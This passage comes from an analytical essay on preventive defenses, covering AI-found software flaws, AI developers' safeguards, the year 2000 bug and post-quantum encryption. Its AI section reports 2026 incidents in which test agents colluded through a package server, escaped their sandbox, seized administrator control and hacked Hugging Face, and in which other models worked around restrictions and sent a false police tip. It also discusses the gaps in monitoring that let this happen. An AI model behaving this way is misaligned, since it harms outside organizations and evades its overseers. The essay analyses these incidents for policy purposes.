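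The list is weak evidence that fixing AI-found flaws led to outages. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple were all launch partners in Anthropic's program and presumably had many flaws to fix, but they are also among the largest companies in the world and would appear on most lists of outages that make the news. Microsoft also said AI had not caused its outage. Estimates of insured losses from the Microsoft outage ranged from $100 million to $700 million, according to Claims Journal. They indicate what an outage at a shared supplier can cost, but they don't measure the cost of patching.

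DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports a warning from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Old systems add to that risk. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade computers that were not designed for present-day threats. These systems may have no spare copy for testing patches, and the engineers who built them may have retired. Replacing such a system takes months or years, so a company that started in April could not have finished by October. It could, however, have identified which of its systems would be hardest to patch.

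Waiting is worth less if the firm then has to buy its defense in a hurry. In the earlier worked example, the defense cost 100 whether the firm bought it immediately or after its first loss, and waiting was worth 14, against 11 for buying now. If a rushed purchase costs 110 because of overtime and some outages, waiting is worth only 7. The first loss is also larger when everyone is attacked at once. A firm that planned to call in experts after a break-in, and called Sygnia on 29 October, had to look for someone else while the intruder was still inside.

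## AI developers' own safeguards, before and after incidents

Banks and hospitals usually learn about a new attack after it has caused losses. AI developers can learn sooner because they test models before release, and a few times they have strengthened their safeguards based on test results alone. But in 2026, AI agents escaped developers' tests and broke into other organizations' computers, partly because the developers ran the tests without safeguards they already used for customers.

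### Safeguards that a test sets off

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon, and specifies the protections a model with that ability would need. It then tests each new model, and if the model has the ability, the developer must put those protections in place before releasing it.

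Anthropic applied its threshold for such weapons on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its researchers had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but they could not rule it out, although they had ruled it out for earlier models. Anthropic therefore added programs that read conversations as they happen and block help with making the weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, some of them to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

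Acting early made sense here. Anthropic could have loosened the filters if they had turned out to be unnecessary, after losing some computing time and wrongly blocking some harmless questions, but it could not have recalled stolen weights.

The policy was weaker on dangers that come from the model itself. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) noted in October that it had so far come into force mainly against misuse by people. Its commitments on a model's own harmful behavior applied only above a threshold that Anthropic had not reached. They assessed that risk anyway, as practice, and judged it very low but not negligible. The incidents of 2026 don't refute their assessment, which concerned actions that could contribute to a catastrophe, but those incidents did come from the models' own behavior.

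### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages, used flaws in that server to reach the internet, and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

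The dates below come from that account and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left messages for one another, then reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the package server | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the intrusion, closed the known routes and resumed testing |
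| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody had noticed |
| 19 to 21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Detected the activity, told Hugging Face and then the public |

OpenAI understood what was happening nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and almost eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents on the internet. By then, Hugging Face had ended the attack and had announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

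About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Record, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, but its security team had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face did much of the cleanup, although OpenAI had decided how to run the test.

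OpenAI was already using AI to monitor the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run these monitors on the ExploitGym tests. It estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because it refers to the August version of the system, which OpenAI had improved by studying the incident. OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

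OpenAI (2026) explained in July that it left some safeguards off because it wanted to measure the most a model could do, and a filter that stops a model from hacking would spoil the measurement. That was a good reason to leave off filters, but it doesn't apply to monitoring, which lets staff watch a test without changing its result.

Better monitoring might not have been enough, however. The alert of 27 June reached the on-call staff, who advised that the test could continue. The people in charge on 5 July did not know what the internal team had seen in May. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By 26 August it also required monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It had paused one kind of training on its newest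 models, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the incident. Two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reports. The warnings that staff had missed came in May and June, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

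A second outside review, by METR, examined the monitoring. METR reported in October that when its testers began work that summer, the system they examined did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI wrote in August that it had been monitoring many such runs, so the two may be describing different systems. After the review, OpenAI said that it now monitored every such run and every test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It had announced a similar rule in August, so the review probably sped up or extended a change that the break-in had prompted.

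### Other developers check their records

OpenAI's disclosure of an incident prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a company that helped to run the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but they were connected to the internet. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents in total, all in tests built by the same partner (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

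Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester that had not told the models to stay off the internet. METR had recently documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Like the pipeline operators who had been warned, the AI industry had a written record of the danger and changed its practice only after a break-in.

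The smallest incidents took the longest to be disclosed. In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age. Hugging Face, which had noticed a large attack and announced it, heard from OpenAI within nine days. A police force, however, has no reason to investigate a tip it has marked as spam. When an agent's action does little damage, the developer's own records may be the only way to discover it.

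On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered the Philadelphia tip and other actions on real websites. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could have done so in July, when it learned that a test it had believed to be offline had internet access, but it treated that as one partner's mistake.

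### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted to make the weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts on its users' intentions and human values. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It was already moving more than 100 employees from building models to work on safety and security.

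Whether this counts as an early defense depends on whose harm matters. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that every leading AI company should act as if it had happened to them. By that account, Anthropic was responding to a rival's incident, which makes the delay reactive. But the break-in did little economic damage. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet, and nothing like that has happened. Anthropic treated a small accident as a warning of a large one, unlike managers who count only disasters.

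The delay also differed from the safeguards of May 2025 because no threshold required it. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The company thought it made little sense to bind itself while competitors went ahead. Nine months later it decided that its next model needed a higher standard of security and alignment than it had, and waited, but it could also lower that standard because it had set the standard itself.

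### What holds developers back

AI developers can change their own safety thresholds. About a week before Anthropic activated its protections in May 2025, it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to meet. Under its policy as revised in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Developers may have good reasons for such changes, because the first version of a standard is often badly designed. But the pressure to make them is greatest when a model is finished before its safeguards.

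Most of that pressure comes from competition. Amodei describes a race in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, states that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay would prevent an average of $5 billion in harm, $1 billion of which would fall on the developer. If the developer delays alone, it loses $3 billion in sales, mostly to rivals, so it doesn't delay. If every developer delays, customers have nowhere else to go and each developer loses perhaps $0.5 billion, which makes the delay worthwhile for all of them.

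Amodei believes that competition can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, and that rivals who hear this take more interest in the practice. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced a delay to its next model's release, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, but it suggests that shareholders didn't expect Anthropic to fall far behind.

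A company that is ahead in AI development also has less to lose from a general slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei first proposed one, and doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

Developers who want to slow down together face antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Amodei conceded in his September essay that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably in public. Within a week, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman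 said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Before 2021, cyber insurers also worried that agreeing on minimum standards could violate antitrust law.

Antitrust law is a poor excuse for a company's failure to monitor a test or disconnect it from the internet, because neither step required a rival's consent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes internal pacing, which a company can do alone, from pacing across the field, which needs the government.

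Secrecy weakens the outside pressure that might have corrected those lapses. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so customers could not refuse to buy it and safeguards applied at release would not have covered it. Outsiders also cannot tell how much a company gives up by pausing voluntarily. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. The best available remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic promised this in September and has since begun.

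### How much time a pause buys

The usual objection to pausing AI development early is that it adds little safety and gives competitors a large advantage. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to show researchers how more capable ones go wrong. This is an option-value argument, since extra time is more useful once there is something to study. He also opposes stopping altogether now, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

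Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (median). He thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because pretraining is only one part of the work, and Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

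Anthropic's other experiment, which might do more, is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. The group estimates that doing this for every model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent support. These delays are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which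 is only slightly behind.

These estimates undercut both halves of the objection. If six weeks without pretraining set back Anthropic's capabilities by only a few days, the company has fallen only slightly behind where it would have been, though it may still lose sales while customers wait for the model. The estimates also measure only the time until dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas Anthropic wanted the six weeks to secure the weights. If that work prevents a theft, its benefit depends little on how many days the technology was delayed. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much safer the work has made the company.

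Lifland thinks the measures are a step in the right direction but fall far short. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants a slowdown lasting years, which would require an agreement with China because America's lead is much shorter than that. It also distrusts thresholds as a way to set the pace. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because inspectors could at least measure that, whereas experts still disagree about how to judge whether a model is safe.

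### Rules that followed the incidents

Governments began to act within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 29 September, ten weeks after the disclosure, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors will check against are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

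The accord's deadlines apply to every signatory whether or not its agents have caused harm, which gives the less affected companies an early defense. But the commitments are voluntary, whereas the Transportation Security Administration issued mandatory orders three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's own timeline will probably be important evidence, because it records the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue. A ruling against OpenAI would lead developers to expect to bear more of the loss from such incidents, much as the liability shift did for shops without chip readers. It could also make developers more reluctant to publish such detailed accounts.

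Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, according to a quotation in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees but thinks lawsuits alone are not enough, because no court could make a developer pay in full for a catastrophe, though it can pay for a break-in at another company. California's legislature was advancing a bill, SB-813, on independent organizations that would verify AI developers' safety, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

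The European Union had written its rules before any of these incidents. Its AI Act allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose models and fine their developers from 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of both as early as that month. The act's exemption for research may be an obstacle, according to The Next Web, because some lawyers argue that it covers models being tested inside a company, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

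## The year 2000 bug and post-quantum encryption, repaired ahead of the harm

The EU gave itself power over AI developers from a fixed date, whether or not any of them had caused harm by then. Companies and governments have also worked toward a date on two much larger repairs. In the late 1990s they spent hundreds of billions of dollars changing how computers stored the year. They are now replacing the encryption that a large quantum computer could break, although nobody has built such a machine.

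### A fault with a known date

Many older programs stored a year as two digits, because memory was expensive and few programmers expected their work to run for 30 years. On 1 January 2000 such a program would treat 00 as 1900. A bank's computer calculating the age of a loan made in 1998 would subtract 98 from 00 and get minus 98 years instead of two.

The programmer Bob Bemer warned about the year 2000 bug in print in the 1970s. The remedy, rewriting the dates, was already available, but organizations took about 25 years to adopt it widely. Much of that delay was sensible, because companies scrapped most programs of the 1970s long before 2000. The US Social Security Administration started its repairs in 1989, after one of its programs failed on dates beyond 1999, and had some 30 million lines of code to check. Most organizations started after 1995, ahead of the harm but long after Bemer's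 warning.

Managers could check for the year 2000 bug without trusting a forecast, by setting a test machine's clock to the last minute of 1999 and seeing what broke. Some systems also failed before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of tills that crashed when a customer paid with a card expiring in 2000.

The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion fixing the year 2000 bug, and the research company Gartner estimated worldwide spending at $300 billion to $600 billion. These totals are rough, partly because many companies replaced old systems they would have replaced a few years later anyway.

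### Disclosure, inspection and two laws

In August 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, told listed companies to disclose how ready they were for the year 2000 bug, what the repairs cost, what could still go wrong and what they would do if it did. Shareholders could then compare companies before anything had failed.

Bank supervisors examined every American bank, graded its progress and set 30 June 1999 as the date for finishing repairs to critical systems, which left six months to deal with banks that had fallen behind. In the spring of 1999 hundreds of securities firms also set their clocks to the new year and rehearsed trading with one another, which tested the connections between firms as well as each firm's own computers.

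Congress passed two laws on the year 2000 bug. The first, in October 1998, gave companies some protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes in statements about their readiness. It also exempted cooperation on repairs from antitrust law for a limited time, much as Amodei asked the government to do for AI safety talks in 2026. The second, in July 1999, capped punitive damages against small businesses and required most people with a claim to notify the supplier and allow up to 90 days for a fix before suing. Limiting liability can weaken the incentive to make repairs. But the second law came less than six months before January 1, 2000, when most large suppliers had already done much of the work, so it probably affected lawsuits more than repairs.

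### Was the money wasted?

Very little broke. The Pentagon lost data from some of its spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't notice the error for months.

Critics pointed out that Italy and Russia had started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet also had few failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary. He also noted that many small firms and schools had done little and suffered no great harm. They could have waited and repaired whatever failed.

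One reply is that the countries that started late depended less on computers, and another is that they used the same American software as everyone else. If a country relies on 100 software packages and foreign makers have already repaired 90, it has to repair only ten itself. Its low bill is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the makers had also waited.

Repairing systems after they fail also works better when one firm is affected than when all of them are. A repair crew that can fix five systems a week will deal with a single failure within days. If the systems of 50 customers fail on the same morning, the last customer waits ten weeks, which is too long for a bank to rely on paper records, though a shop can.

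The comparison between countries is therefore fair evidence that rich countries overspent on small firms and simple equipment, but weak evidence against the repairs at banks, pension agencies and large companies, whose own tests had shown programs failing. Thorough enforcement of a defense makes it harder to prove that the defense was needed. A better study would compare similar banks that did and did not make the repairs, but supervisors made sure that hardly any bank skipped them.

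### Why the harm can precede the quantum computer

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo, such as multiplying two huge prime numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could undo them quickly.

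An attacker can copy encrypted data today, store it, and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca pointed out that data is at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to switch encryption exceed the years until the quantum computer arrives. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 15 years, the switch takes five, and the computer arrives in 12. Records sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 20, eight years after the computer arrives. Even an immediate switch would not protect records sent in the past three years.

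The usual reason to wait is weak for post-quantum encryption, because switching later cannot protect data that somebody has already copied. The date of the first loss is also unknown. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist in New Zealand, doubts that the danger is urgent. He has argued that quantum computers have factored only trivially small numbers and that the money would do more good against everyday attacks. His argument resembles Herley's case against defending against every possible attack. In April, Cloudflare (2026) responded to this kind of reasoning, arguing that factoring records are a poor guide because hardware, error correction and software improve separately and then combine. A week earlier, Google had announced a much faster way for a quantum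 computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web. The company Oratomic had estimated that one type of machine would need only about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to do it. Cloudflare concluded that the danger would arrive well before the usual forecasts of 2035 or later. Cloudflare sells services that include post-quantum encryption, though it was not charging customers extra for it.

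### Choosing the remedy

In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to propose replacements for encryption that quantum computers could break. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six public conferences on choosing the standards between April 2018 and September 2025. Rivals attacked one another's proposals during those years, and in 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, one of the surviving candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real connections in 2019, but they had combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

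NIST (2024) published the first three standards on 13 August 2024 and encouraged administrators to begin switching as soon as possible. SIKE's failure is a good reason to have waited for those standards before building anything permanent. Web companies were able to act sooner by using hybrids, which combine old and new methods, so they did not have to rely entirely on the new ones.

### A changed default and a long list of upgrades

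In 2022, two years before the standards were final, Cloudflare turned on post-quantum encryption for all the websites it serves. A visitor's browser must also support it, and recent versions of Chrome, Edge and Firefox do, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*. Neither the site's owner nor the visitor has to do anything. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that the protected share of human traffic passed half in the last week of October 2025. Wide adoption took about 14 months from the final standards.

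GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of non-bot traffic to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption by December 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure because it includes bots: 57.3% of all requests from July to September, up from 32% a year earlier. Neither figure covers the connection between Cloudflare and a site's own server, which may still use the old encryption.

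The 73% also covers only the secret key. To check that it has reached the real website, a browser still relies on digital signatures that a quantum computer could forge. Delay made more sense here, since no quantum computer able to forge them exists today. Switching sooner would also have meant sending much more data. The smallest signature in the main new standard takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. A browser may check five signatures when it opens a page, which would come to about 12,000 bytes instead of 320. Cloudflare is working with Chrome on a more compact certificate and hopes to be ready to issue it by the end of March 2027, but it still needs Chrome's approval before the browser will trust it.

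Organizations that run their own equipment have moved more slowly. In April, more than two-thirds of human web traffic to Cloudflare had post-quantum encryption, but Cloudflare described the private links between companies' offices as "a different story", held back partly by specialized hardware. Industries with old devices that nobody can upgrade may have to send their traffic through a protected tunnel, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. A bank has cash machines, payment terminals, key-storage hardware and connections to other banks, and the new encryption protects a connection only if both ends support it. In December 2025, NIST (2025) acknowledged that the transition had exposed significant difficulties in adapting applications.

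Governments have set dates for adopting post-quantum encryption instead of waiting for a loss. A 2022 presidential memorandum aimed for 2035, and *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an executive order of 22 June, brought forward the deadlines for the most important civilian systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the NSA's purchasing rule and Google's target.

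| Who has to switch | What changes | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases must resist quantum attack | From 1 January 2027 |
| Cloudflare, by its own choice | All its products | End of 2027 |
| Google, by its own choice | Its own encryption | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | Agreement on secret keys | 31 December 2030 |
| The same agencies and systems | Digital signatures | 31 December 2031 |
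| Federal contractors, under a rule still to come | Government encryption standards | 31 December 2030 |

The order depends on Congress providing the money. In 2024 the White House estimated that the switch would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035, excluding national security systems. Staff may also run short. An official quoted by CyberScoop said that NIST would have a smaller backlog if it had not recently lost people. NIST published its final guide to the transition, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026, 26 months after the standards.

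### December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an AI model's results on lattices, the grids of points in many dimensions on which the main new standards rest. The most prominent was a quantum attack on the structured kind of lattice those standards use. Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to outside cryptographers, who published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the results.

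The cryptographers found that the attack does not threaten the standards at present. The number of operations it needs grows unexpectedly slowly as each structured block gets larger, but the standards keep the blocks at one size and gain strength by adding more of them. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The cryptographers expect others to improve the attack soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will matter in practice. They still advised organizations to keep switching, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far less effort.

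It also recommended using hybrids, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and building systems in which engineers can replace one method quickly. It said NIST should standardize methods based on different mathematics. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) notes that the non-lattice backup for key exchange is unfinished.

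Two days later American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but asked industry to upgrade quickly, and the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up at once. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call. Matishak and Martin report that it was unclear that day whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research, but the NSA still directed organizations to the lattice-based standards in its guidance. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's results, and urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch, starting with their riskiest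 systems. The same day Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027.

The officials did not say which encryption was weak. Soghoian (2026) objects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people panic without solid information, which makes a major upgrade more expensive. There is a good reason for secrecy, since naming the weakness would help attackers find it. But managers cannot decide which systems to fix first without knowing which are weak, and the November outages had just shown the damage hurried changes can do. Richard Horne of the NCSC advised faster planning for organizations with sensitive data or critical systems and a "measured approach" for most others.

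The switch to post-quantum encryption will look like a waste if no quantum computer able to break current encryption is ever built, and it will look much the same if one is built after everyone has switched. Even a failure to switch in time may go unnoticed, because a government that decrypts a rival's old messages has every reason to keep that secret. With the year 2000 bug, the arrival of the date at least settled whether unrepaired programs would fail.

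### What AI-enabled attacks lack

In both cases, experts agreed on the fault well before the public saw any damage. They argued about how much would break, or when a quantum computer able to break current encryption would arrive, but programmers could demonstrate the date error and nobody disputed Shor's mathematics. Specialists agree that AI makes attacks cheaper, but not on how many attacks use it or how fast that number is growing. An overestimate, such as the withdrawn figure of 80%, makes the next warning easier to ignore.

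The year 2000 bug also had a deadline that no company could postpone. No one knows when quantum computers will be able to break current encryption, so governments have set their own deadlines for replacing it, much as the card networks set a date when shops would start to bear fraud losses. For AI-enabled hacking, the only guide to timing was Anthropic's forecast, and the large attacks came sooner than it implied. A regulator could still set a deadline for a particular safeguard without knowing when the attacks will peak.

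The lack of a final repair is harder to make up for. Once a programmer had corrected a date for the year 2000, nobody was trying to get around the correction. Cryptographers can improve an attack, which is why the review group wants replaceable parts, but they do so over years and mostly in public. Fraudsters moved from cloned cards to online purchases and from fake login pages to device codes within months of meeting a good defense, so companies have to keep maintaining their logins and installing patches.

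Cloudflare and the browser makers changed encryption for billions of connections, and software makers' year 2000 repairs reached countries that had done little themselves. Vendors can similarly protect many users' logins by changing a default setting. But they cannot call a finance director back to confirm a payment, and the roughly 200 organizations that Anthropic helped to find software flaws in 2026 could not install the patches on their customers' machines.

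Supervision varies in the same way. American examiners visited every bank before 2000, while the pipeline orders cover 100 operators, and the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 had no deadline and nobody to check who followed it. Bank supervisors could already ask each bank how it confirms large payments and whether a cloned voice can authorize a transfer, but most other companies whose staff take calls from cloned voices have no supervisor who would ask.
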